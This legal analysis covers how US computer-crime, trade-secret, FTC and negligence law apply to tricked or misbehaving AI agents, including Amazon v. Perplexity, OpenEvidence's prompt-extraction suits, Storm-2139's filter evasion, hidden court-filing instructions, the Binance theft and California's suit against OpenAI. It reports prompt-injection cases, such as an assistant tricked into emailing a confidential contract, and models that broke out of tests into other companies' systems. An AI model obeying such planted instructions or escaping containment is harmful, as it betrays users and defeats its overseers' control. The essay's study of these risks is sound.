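The federal government has so far relied on existing statutes. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to get into computers illegally (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). The order also mentions people who employ AI agents to access data unlawfully for a criminal purpose, and a prosecutor might argue that the attacker employed Anna's agent. But the order creates no new offences, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, so the prosecutor would still have to show that sending the email amounted to accessing the files.

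## What have courts decided about tricked and misbehaving AI systems?

The ruling closest to Anna's case is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided on August 4, 2026, by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, this was the first time a federal appeals court considered how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The case involved a shopping assistant that nobody had tricked, but the judges had to decide who accesses a computer when an agent acts. A prosecution of Anna's attacker would depend on the same question. Courts have answered fewer questions in the best-known lawsuits over actual trickery, because the plaintiff withdrew or the parties settled.

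### Who enters when an agent shops?

Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a web browser called Comet that runs on the user's computer. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop for the user. When asked to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for the next step, and the Assistant carries them out in the browser, where the user may be logged in to their Amazon account.

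Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to use its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to have the Assistant send an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's computer-crime statute. Amazon said it was protecting its customers' accounts, while Perplexity said Amazon was protecting its advertising, which an agent doesn't look at the way a shopper does.

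On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that customers' permission was not enough to let a company keep using their Facebook accounts after Facebook told it in writing to stop. Judge Chesney saw Perplexity in the same position. The Ninth Circuit put her order on hold before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

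The appeal judges seemed unsure at the hearing in June. One suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. Another said a 1986 law was "not really built" for AI and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

The judges avoided that last question. They followed *Van Buren* in treating access as entry into a computer system, and asked who had entered Amazon's. Perplexity's servers exchanged screenshots and instructions with the user's computer, and only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges distinguished *Power Ventures* on the same basis, because Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

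The panel also rejected Amazon's second argument, that Perplexity entered by means of the Assistant. The CFAA's offences begin with the word "whoever", which means a person or a company, and the judges wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer was the person using it. The panel added that courts must resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, even in a civil case, because the same words define the crime. It worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity get in.

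The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence presented at an early stage. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their statement that "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), they did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization, whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss it needed to sue, or whether a developer with more control over its agent would itself be accessing a site. They also left Amazon free to sue in tort or to restrict agents through its terms of service.

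On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" entering secure systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court denied the request on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court.

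The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief making a similar argument, called the result legally and technically correct. The court's reading of "access" is hard to fault, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on which computer sends the request. Perplexity could offer the same assistant in a browser running on its own servers. Customers would notice little difference, but Perplexity's machines would then communicate directly with Amazon's, and Perplexity would lose its best argument. Wilson Sonsini already advises developers to avoid such direct connections. In a comment on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what agent companies do to help their users, and to find that some go too far, though the limit is not yet clear.

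### When the user never wanted the act

Because Perplexity's customers wanted to shop on Amazon, the panel had no reason to consider an agent that acts against its user's wishes, such as one that sends Anna's contract to a stranger.

A court that applied the ruling mechanically would say that Anna entered the file store with her assistant's help. She was allowed in, so there was no unauthorized access. Suppose instead that the attacker's email had tricked the assistant into opening a colleague's private folder, which Anna was not allowed to see. Anna would count as having accessed the folder. She would have committed no crime, because the CFAA requires intentional access and she knew nothing about it, and the assistant can't be guilty either, because it is a tool.

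The decision could help Anna's attacker. Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant step-by-step instructions for navigating Amazon, yet the judges held that Perplexity itself had not accessed Amazon. Anna's attacker wrote one sentence and never connected to the file store. A defence lawyer would argue that if sending detailed instructions to an agent is not access, sending a single instruction can't be.

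A prosecutor could answer that the judges attributed the access to the user because the user had asked for the task, whereas nobody on Anna's side asked for the contract to leave the company. If an assistant is a tool, it was the attacker's tool for that one action. This seems the better reading, since the panel was trying to identify the person the software was acting for, and it feared punishing people who use an agent for ordinary purposes, not thieves. In a criminal case, the prosecutor could also invoke 18 U.S.C. 2(b), the rule on wilfully causing a crime, which was not at issue between Amazon and Perplexity.

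A prosecutor would have more grounds for a case under California's statute. It defines access to include instructing a computer and causing output from it, and the panel described the relevant person as the one "accessing or causing the access". Amazon still lost under it because the judges thought the customers caused the access. It is much easier to argue that the attacker caused the access in Anna's case.

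The company that supplied Anna's assistant is in a different position from Perplexity. Many office assistants, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, connect to the customer's files from the vendor's servers, so the vendor could not rely on the route its messages take. But it wouldn't need to, because the customer has given it permission to connect. Anna's employer would have to look to its contract or to tort law, which the Ninth Circuit left open. Bristows' *Agentic AI* warns that contracts may give customers very little recourse if a supplier's agent misbehaves.

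### Break-ins that no person chose

In Anna's case, it is easy to find a person with bad intentions but hard to show that this person entered any system. In the intrusions of July 2026, by contrast, AI models broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and plainly entered third parties' systems, but no person had chosen those systems as targets.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning helps the victims prove access. A model that runs on its developer's machines and connects directly to someone else's looks much more like Power Ventures than Comet, so a court could well decide that the developer accessed the victim's computer, using the model as its tool.

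A prosecutor would still have to identify a person with the required state of mind, because every CFAA offence that might apply depends on what someone intended or knew, even where recklessness is enough for the damage itself. American courts attribute to a company what its employees knew and intended. If the employees meant to run a contained test, there is no such intent or knowledge to attribute to the company.

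A model may write out a plan to enter a system before doing it. If the model is a tool, though, that plan is not a person's, so it is hard to use as evidence of intent. It would also be odd to treat the plan as the company's intent, since the company would become a criminal because of text that none of its employees had read.

The developer's position would be worse if an engineer watched a model attack an outside system and let it continue, or if a manager told a model to break into whatever it could find on the open internet, even without naming a company. In either case, someone would have made a choice about the system attacked. Without facts like these, the victims' more natural claim is negligence. They would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care in containing the test, but not that anyone wanted the intrusion.

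### Asking a chatbot for its instructions

When an attacker types the prompts personally, a plaintiff can easily identify who acted. OpenEvidence makes a chatbot that answers medical questions, with free, unlimited use for licensed health professionals and a limited version for the public. In 2025 it sued three competitors, accusing them of trying to trick the chatbot into revealing its system prompt and other inner workings.

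In its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence accused Pathway Medical, a Montreal company, and its co-founder Louis Mullie of dozens of prompt injections over many months, some of which added a request for the hidden instructions to an ordinary question about a drug. OpenEvidence also alleged that Mullie registered with the professional identification number of someone in Florida. Its claims covered trade secrets, the CFAA, breach of contract, unfair competition and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works.

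OpenEvidence accepted that companies test each other's chatbots. It compared this to a soda maker buying a rival's drink and tasting it, and compared prompt injection to sneaking into the rival's premises for the recipe. OpenEvidence thereby assumed what it had to prove, that prompt injection went beyond permitted access. Pathway's position was that it had stayed within the access given to ordinary users.

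Pathway Medical argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the whole affair was one 15-minute chat with a public website. It said it had learned nothing because the chatbot kept replying, in various wordings, that the question was outside its scope. It also said that Mullie, a Canadian doctor, had no American number to enter and had otherwise registered under his own name. It added that OpenEvidence's staff had done much the same on Pathway's site.

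Pathway used these facts to make two main arguments about the CFAA. The first was that anyone could question the chatbot without logging in, and the Ninth Circuit had held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that the ban on access without authorization does not apply to the public parts of a website. The second was that (a)(2) requires the defendant to obtain information. Pathway also objected to counting the cost of blocking its accounts as a loss, because the chat had not damaged or slowed anything.

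The *hiQ* argument is stronger for the chat than for the system prompt. LinkedIn showed the profiles that hiQ copied to anyone who visited. OpenEvidence made its chatbot public but tried to keep the prompt hidden, so a judge would have had to decide whether a question typed into a public chat box can cross a boundary inside the model. *Van Buren* left open this question about "areas" of a model, and the Massachusetts case could have provided the first answer.

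On the DMCA, Pathway cited a 2024 recommendation by the US Copyright Office. Researchers had wanted assurance that they could test AI safeguards without breaking the law on digital locks. By Pathway's account, the Office concluded that adversarial prompts do not circumvent anything, because they are technically indistinguishable from ordinary prompts. The Office does not interpret the CFAA, but a jailbreaker's lawyer could make the same argument under that law about a gate that receives every prompt the same way.

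None of the three suits produced a decision on these arguments.

| Defendant | Filed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway Medical | February 2025, Massachusetts | OpenEvidence withdrew in October 2025, after Doximity bought Pathway |
| Veracity Health | June 2025, Northern California | The parties told the court in October 2025 that they had settled |
| Doximity | June 2025, Massachusetts | The parties settled in October 2026, after a pause for mediation |

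OpenEvidence kept the right to sue Pathway again and said it would press the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). By then, two of the rivals had accused OpenEvidence of using the courts to harass and defame them. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) describes lawsuits in both directions and accusations of corporate espionage and of impersonating doctors. OpenEvidence and Doximity settled before any court had decided whether coaxing a chatbot into revealing its instructions is unlawful.

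### Improper means and reverse engineering

OpenEvidence's trade-secret claim doesn't require proof that anyone entered a computer. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and if it is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. One way to misappropriate a trade secret is to acquire it through "improper means", which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and electronic espionage. Reverse engineering is lawful, so a company may buy a competitor's product, take it apart and work out how it was made.

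Prompt extraction partly resembles both. Like a reverse engineer, the person uses a product that is open to them and studies its output. But they may also get the secret by misleading the product, and the output can be the secret itself, already written down.

The leading case on improper means is *duPont v. Christopher*, decided by a federal appeals court in 1970. Someone hired the Christophers to photograph a new chemical plant from an aeroplane before duPont had put the roof on. They flew in public airspace and did not trespass, but the court held that they had used improper means because their conduct fell below accepted standards of commercial morality. The court objected to taking a secret by devious methods when defences against them "are not reasonably available", and did not expect duPont to put a temporary roof over a building site.

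In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the defendants used a bot to collect life-insurance quotes from Compulife's database. Anyone could look up a quote online, but the bot collected far more than a person could have gathered by hand. The appeals court held that this could be improper even though each quote was public, and that an owner's weak protection does not by itself make the taking proper.

Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, conclude from these and similar cases that existing authority favours treating prompt extraction as misappropriation, though no court has definitively decided the matter. They point to a ruling that reverse engineering a secret is a defence only if the defendant actually did it, not merely because someone could have.

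They make a good case that the means were improper. A person who disguises a request for confidential instructions as a medical question is being devious in roughly the way the *duPont* court had in mind. It is less clear that developers had no defences available. No developer can guarantee that a model won't reveal its prompt, which is a reason to protect developers from people who exploit this. But a developer who knows this can keep its most valuable ideas out of the prompt and put them in ordinary software that the model never reads.

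Proving secrecy is the greater difficulty, and *Compulife* doesn't remove it. Weak protection may not excuse the person who took a chatbot's prompt, but the owner still has to show that the prompt was a secret, which is harder when the chatbot is easy to trick. According to Bush and Gray, Doximity challenged OpenEvidence on this point by quoting OpenEvidence's own statement that "any member of the public could easily" get the information by asking. OpenEvidence later amended its complaint to drop the trade-secret claim and rely on unauthorized access and business torts instead.

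Some prompts may not be valuable secrets. Pathway noted that Anthropic publishes its system prompts, and complained that OpenEvidence had called its own prompt a "crown jewel" and a "brain" without identifying what in it was worth protecting. In *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*, OpenEvidence's lawyer said that the law clearly protects underlying computer code. But a system prompt is usually written as instructions in ordinary language, and the law would protect it only for what it contains. A line telling a model to be polite to doctors has no value as a secret, while a detailed method for choosing between conflicting medical studies might have some.

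Pathway's simplest defence was that it had obtained nothing. Misappropriation requires acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, and Pathway argued that a failed attempt is not enough. The Act lets judges issue injunctions against threatened misappropriation, so a failed attempt may still lead to an injunction, but damages are hard to get.

Trade-secret law may suit Anna's case better than it suited OpenEvidence's. Her draft contract could be a trade secret if it contained, say, prices that a competitor would pay to know, and her company kept it in a private file store. The attacker lied about Ben's address, and misrepresentation is on the statutory list, so the company could sue without showing that the attacker entered anything. Federal law also makes it a crime to obtain a trade secret by "fraud, artifice, or deception" for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, knowing that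 this will injure the owner. As with wire fraud, the attacker could argue that only a program was deceived, though neither provision says who must be deceived.

### Stolen keys and evaded filters

Microsoft had an easier task in December 2024, when it filed suit in a Virginia federal court against a group it calls Storm-2139. According to its complaint, the defendants used paying customers' API keys to reach its Azure OpenAI service. An API key is a long password that one program sends to another. Microsoft said the defendants combined the stolen keys with software designed to get requests past the service's content filters, and supplied other people with the means to generate harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

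Microsoft sued under the CFAA, among other laws, and quickly obtained an order that let it seize a website the group relied on. The order is weak evidence that courts treat evading AI safeguards as hacking, though it is sometimes cited that way. The defendants had used other people's credentials, which is unauthorized access on almost any reading of *Van Buren*, and the judge issued the first order before hearing from them. The court could help Microsoft without deciding whether it would also have been hacking if the defendants had paid for their own accounts and then got around the filters.

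The false identification number has a similar role in the OpenEvidence complaint. If Mullie used another person's number to get an account, OpenEvidence could argue that he gained access by lying, and would depend less on persuading a judge that the questions themselves were an attack. The argument about lying is much weaker if he could have asked the same questions without an account, as Pathway maintained.

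### Instructions hidden in court papers

Judges have been more willing to act when the trickery was aimed at their own proceedings. In May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, fined two lawyers who had hidden an instruction to AI in a petition, using white text on a white background that software could extract but a reader wouldn't see. The instruction was to contest the petition only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged. Bush and Gray describe it as an attempt to manipulate Galileu, an AI tool that helps Brazilian labour judges draft decisions, but the wording seems better suited to an opposing lawyer's AI, since judges don't contest petitions.

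Galileu detected the hidden text and blocked it. The court fined the lawyers R$84,000 (about $16,500), a tenth of the value of the case, and referred them to the bar association. It held that they had broken their duty of good faith as soon as they inserted the command, "regardless of whether it achieved its result".

In August 2026, the court in a Connecticut case, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, also punished hidden instructions as an abuse of its process rather than as hacking.

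This approach avoids most of the problems that a CFAA claim would face. A judge doesn't have to decide whether a petition "accessed" the court's software, whether a sentence is a command, or whether a model has separate areas. The trick also doesn't have to work, whereas failure was one of Pathway's best defences. People who file papers in court owe the court honesty, and hiding text from human readers while addressing it to a machine is good evidence of bad faith. American judges can rely on their inherent authority and on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which allows sanctions for improper filings. Lawyers also have professional duties of candour and fairness.

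Those duties apply only to people who have taken on a role in a case. Bush and Gray think the greater danger comes from people with no such role, such as a competitor who sends a demand letter with hidden text telling the recipient's AI to overlook a weak point. Job applicants are already hiding text in their CVs. A study that Bush and Gray cite found hidden injections in about 1% of nearly 200,000 real CVs, and more than nine-tenths of these were made-up skills, jobs or qualifications rather than instructions. A court can't fine any of these people for abusing its process, so the recipient would have to rely on the law of fraud, trade secrets, unfair competition or computer access.

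## When is security legally adequate, and can an easily tricked system pass?

The stranger who emailed Anna's assistant may be anonymous or abroad. The company that sold the assistant is easier to find, and Anna's employer may ask whether that company did enough to prevent the theft. The answer doesn't depend on whether the stranger counts as a hacker. Similarly, a landlord who leaves the street door unlocked may owe the tenants compensation after a theft, whatever offence the thief committed.

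European data-protection law treats the two questions separately. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. Regulators apply this to a medical letter posted to the wrong patient. If Anna's contract gives Ben's salary, sending it to a stranger could be a breach even if courts agreed that the stranger had accessed nothing. But a breach doesn't prove that security was inadequate, since a company can take every precaution the law requires and still lose data.

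### Precautions in proportion to the risk

Most security laws require reasonable security, meaning precautions in proportion to the risk. The GDPR, for example, requires companies to consider the state of the art, the cost of a measure, and how likely and how severe the harm would be. Security laws rarely list all the precautions a company must take, because a list would soon be out of date and a hospital needs more protection than a flower shop.

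The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces an even more general rule, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices and doesn't mention computers. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must prove that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

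An assistant that strangers can redirect might meet this test. One leaked contract may be a small loss, but the FTC can add up small losses across a product's users. It can also act when injury is likely but hasn't happened yet, so a flaw like EchoLeak could qualify even though Microsoft said it affected no customers.

The vendor would have more arguments on the other two conditions. Anna could not have avoided the theft herself, because she never saw the assistant obey the planted sentence. But if her employer had ignored a clearly explained setting that blocks mail to unknown addresses, the vendor could argue that the employer, as its customer, could reasonably have avoided the injury. The vendor would also point out that the assistant is useful because it reads mail and acts on it. The FTC's best reply would be to name a precaution that keeps most of that usefulness at a modest cost.

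### Guess, Wyndham and LabMD

In 2003, the FTC settled a complaint against the clothing company Guess after a visitor used SQL injection on its website to read customers' credit card numbers. The FTC alleged that the industry knew about such attacks and that simple, publicly available measures would have prevented them. Khanna cites the settlement as giving developers a duty to defend against SQL injection, and suggests that they may owe users a similar duty to defend against prompt injection.

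The settlement supports that less than it seems to. The FTC accused Guess of deception because the company had told customers that it kept their data encrypted and took reasonable steps to protect it. A company that had made no such promises could not have faced the same charge. Guess had also skipped a known fix that works, and no equivalent exists for prompt injection.

The FTC later began to treat poor security as unfair in itself, and the hotel company Wyndham challenged its power to do so. Hackers had broken into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stolen the payment card details of more than 619,000 people. The FTC alleged that the company stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and did not use firewalls at critical points.

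In 2015, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the FTC could bring the case. It rejected Wyndham's argument that a business cannot treat its customers unfairly when criminals have victimised the business too. A company can be liable for harm it should have foreseen even if someone else caused it more directly. This helps anyone who blames a vendor when its system is tricked, because a trick always involves another wrongdoer.

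Wyndham also argued that nobody had told it which precautions to take. The court answered that the statute requires weighing costs against benefits, and that a company is entitled to know only that its conduct could fail that test. The judges accepted that some cases would be close, but they did not think Wyndham's was, particularly after the second attack.

LabMD, a medical laboratory, had more success in 2018. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, exposing a file with personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security programme reasonably designed to protect such data. The Eleventh Circuit, another appeals court, threw out the order because it named no specific act that LabMD had to stop or perform, so a judge could not have told whether the company was obeying it.

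The court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's carelessness was unfair. The ruling therefore limits the orders the FTC can issue more than its power to find a practice unfair. In Anna's case, an order to "make the assistant reasonably resistant to prompt injection" would also be too vague. An order barring the assistant from sending a file to a new address without the user's approval would be specific enough, and an engineer could test whether the vendor had complied.

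### The negligence formula

People who have suffered a loss can also sue for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The best-known attempt to turn reasonable care into arithmetic comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

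B < P × L.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful comparison is between a precaution's cost and how much it lowers the expected loss (P × L).

Suppose Anna's company faces a 4% chance each year that a planted email gets the assistant to send confidential files to a stranger, and that the theft would cost $500,000. These figures, like all those in the table, are invented. The expected loss is 0.04 × $500,000, or $20,000 a year. The company could buy a detector that catches many planted instructions, which would lower P. It could also limit the assistant to the files needed for the current task, which would lower L because a successful attacker would get less.

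| Precaution | P per year | L | Expected loss | Yearly cost (B) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | $500,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Detector | 1% | $500,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 | $11,000 |
| File limits | 4% | $100,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| Both | 1% | $100,000 | $1,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |

Either precaution is worth its cost on its own. The detector costs $6,000 and saves $15,000, and the file limits cost $8,000 and save $16,000. A company that did nothing would therefore be negligent. But once the detector is in place, adding the file limits costs $8,000 and saves only another $4,000, so the formula does not require both.

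The result depends heavily on the claim that the detector lowers P to 1%. Attackers can reword their instructions until the detector misses them. If P falls only to 3%, the detector costs $6,000 but saves only $5,000, so it is no longer worth buying, while the file limits still save $16,000. An estimate of L is easier to defend here because it depends mainly on which files the assistant can open, which an attacker can't change by rewording an email.

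The company also can't take P directly from a vendor's test results. A vendor might report an attack success rate of 2%, the share of attempts that worked in its test. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of working, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. P also depends on how many people try, how often the assistant reads their messages and whether anyone notices the failed attempts.

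Courts seldom have figures like these, and judges usually tell juries to consider what a reasonable person would have done rather than to apply an equation. The formula is still a good guide to the arguments the two sides will make.

### When no precaution is enough

No known precaution brings P close to zero for an assistant that reads strangers' mail and acts on it. If the only complaint were that the model could be tricked at all, a vendor could reasonably answer that it isn't negligent to leave unfixed a problem that nobody can fix. Negligence law doesn't demand perfect safety, so a company that has taken every precaution worth its cost isn't liable merely because an attack succeeded. The victim then bears the loss, unless a contract or another law shifts it.

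But in the example, the file limits were worth having even though they left P at 4%. A vendor can't excuse omitting them by arguing that the model could have been tricked even with them in place.

The company also chose to connect the assistant to all those files and let it email anyone. Suppose blocking email to outside addresses would nearly eliminate this kind of theft but cost $30,000 a year in lost convenience. That is more than the expected loss of $20,000, so the company would not be negligent for allowing outside email. If a law firm used the same assistant and a leak would cost $5 million, the expected loss would be $200,000. The firm would then be negligent for allowing outside email, even though the model is no easier to trick there.

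For some uses, the right precaution may be not to use a model at all. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised this where the remaining risk is unacceptable. The burden of that precaution, B in the formula, is the value of everything the assistant would have done. OpenAI has written, in a passage quoted by Khanna, that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'". A vendor that says this can more easily show that it didn't ignore an available cure, but it will find it hard to claim later that it could not have foreseen an attack.

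### What "too easy" to trick could mean

The FTC's security cases have mostly involved the kind of intrusion that anti-hacking law targets. Calo and colleagues wanted the FTC to treat weak resistance to known tricks as a separate kind of unfairness, because they thought failing to anticipate tricks was as irresponsible as having poor security in general.

This would avoid the arguments about access that courts have struggled with under the CFAA. The FTC would not have to find the attacker or decide whether a sentence is a command. Limiting the duty to known techniques would also protect a company whose product failed against a new one. But they left the standard open, suggesting scrutiny for a product that is too easy to trick, "whatever that comes to mind".

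One objection is that there is no settled best practice for protecting AI models. Guess could have used measures its competitors already knew, but a company protecting a model today can choose among detectors, special training and ways of marking untrusted text, none of which works reliably. If the FTC picked one and punished companies that had picked another, it would be penalising them for a choice that research has not yet settled.

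The objection is fair for the model's own resistance to being tricked, but weaker for the software around the model, where the advice is much more consistent. David C and Willison both advise designers to limit what a tricked model can do, and vendors already do some of this after researchers report a flaw. Without taking a position on how to train a model, a regulator could reasonably ask why a product shipped with an attack route that other vendors had closed years earlier.

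Companies can't set the legal standard just by all doing the same thing. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner responsible because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Prompt injection has no fix as reliable as those radios, so the case is most useful against a vendor that skipped a cheap and effective limit on what its system could do because its competitors had too.

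The FTC can avoid much of this difficulty when a company has made promises about security. If a vendor advertises an assistant as safe from planted instructions and the vendor's own tests show otherwise, the FTC could allege deception, as it did against Guess. It would need to compare the advertisement with the tests, but it would not first have to establish how much resistance is enough.

### Who should have stopped it?

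Several parties could have prevented Anna's loss, and each can blame another. The developer trains the model. The deployer builds it into a product or gives such a product to employees. The user makes the requests.

| Party | What it controls | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model is trained, and what warnings come with it | The product's maker connected the model to private files and outgoing mail |
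| Product's maker | The tools, default permissions and approval steps | The developer's model followed the planted sentence, and the customer chose the settings |
| Anna's employer | Which mailboxes and files the assistant may use | The vendor sold the product for exactly this purpose |
| Anna | The request, and any approval the assistant asks for | She asked it to send a contract to Ben |

Negligence law allows more than one party to be at fault for the same loss, and courts can divide responsibility among them. The Wyndham case is also a useful precedent for considering how control over a system affects responsibility. Many of the hotels were independently owned, but the FTC pursued the parent company, which managed the computer systems and required the hotels to use them.

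By that measure, the product's maker has the most to answer for in Anna's case. It decided that the assistant could email a new address without asking, and it could add an approval step that no email could talk its way past. It can also do this more cheaply than its customers can. If the maker spent $2 million on building file limits into the product and had 10,000 customers, the cost would be $200 each, compared with the $8,000 in the example for a company doing it alone. (These figures are invented too.)

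The developer bears more responsibility if it knows how customers use the model and exaggerates how well the model resists tricks. The employer bears more if it turns off a safeguard or connects the assistant to files it doesn't need. Anna has the weakest duty because she couldn't see what was happening. If the assistant had shown her the attacker's address and she had approved it, the maker would try to blame her. That defence should depend on whether the warning was clear and whether she had already clicked through fifty similar warnings that day.

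The security of assistants that users assemble from separate tools is harder to judge. The person or business that combined the tools may be the only party who could have seen the danger, but a private individual is unlikely to understand it without a warning.

Even when fault is clear, a court may not award damages. American courts often refuse negligence claims between the parties to a contract when the loss is purely financial, and apply the contract's terms instead. Those terms may cap what the vendor owes. The FTC is not bound by them, but it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of its general ban on unfair practices. In response, Khanna proposes an explicit negligence duty for deployers and stricter oversight of agents that can change files or run commands.

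### The Binance theft: stolen access to an AI tool

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, using one of the company's own AI tools in the process. Binance's account suggests that the attackers were helped mainly by access they had already stolen, although some headlines made the tool sound like the cause.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team installed a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned who worked on the team and what they did. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer. After several interviews, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion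 Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) explains that the malware replaced a genuine development tool with one that took commands from the attackers.

On October 20, the attackers used that engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take over systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They emptied five internet-connected wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked.

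Tricking the tool would have meant getting it to follow instructions from someone it should not have obeyed, for instance through a planted document, and Constantin describes no such step. The attackers operated the tool from an employee's machine that they controlled, apparently with that employee's authority. A model that resisted every planted instruction might have obeyed them just as readily, because their instructions seemed to come from an engineer. It is unclear from the public account whether they also had to word their requests deceptively to get past some restriction. Based on what Binance has disclosed, the theft is evidence of misused access rather than of a successful prompt injection.

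This also makes the attackers' legal position much simpler than that of Anna's stranger, because they installed malware and used other people's credentials.

Binance's security is harder to assess. Binance had notice from the June infection, as Wyndham had from the earlier attacks, but Binance responded, whereas Wyndham was accused of doing too little. A court or regulator would want to know why Binance's permissions let a tool available from one engineer's computer help take over two colleagues' systems, and why they let anyone with stolen credentials move so much money so quickly. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the AI tool was the only new element and that the attackers' other steps did not need AI.

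The negligence formula makes expensive precautions easy to justify here. Even if the yearly chance of such a theft were a hypothetical one in a thousand, the expected loss would be $6.3 million a year. Precautions that reduce the size of the loss (L) seem especially worthwhile, such as keeping less money in internet-connected wallets or delaying large transfers until several people approve them. Binance may already have had some of these, and any missing control looks obvious in hindsight. Binance has since rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026).

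Customers might still struggle to show much injury. Binance promised to cover all losses, and by early November about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted. Customers temporarily could not withdraw their money, which may matter a good deal to some of them. But a regulator using the FTC's test would have a weaker case than the size of the theft suggests.

### California's case against OpenAI

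On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, asking the court to judge the company's precautions directly. The suit is over the July intrusions, in which models under test broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had tricked the models, but the suit still matters for systems that can be tricked, because the state's argument concerns what a company must do when it knows it can't rely on a model to behave.

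The California Attorney General's Office relies on two state laws in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is roughly an unreasonable interference with the rights or safety of a considerable number of people.

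The state argues in part that OpenAI failed to contain its models. It alleges that OpenAI knew the models could act unpredictably and destructively, deliberately removed or left out their usual safeguards during experiments, and ran them in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" without proper oversight. The state describes the attack on Hugging Face as entirely foreseeable. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs over several weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

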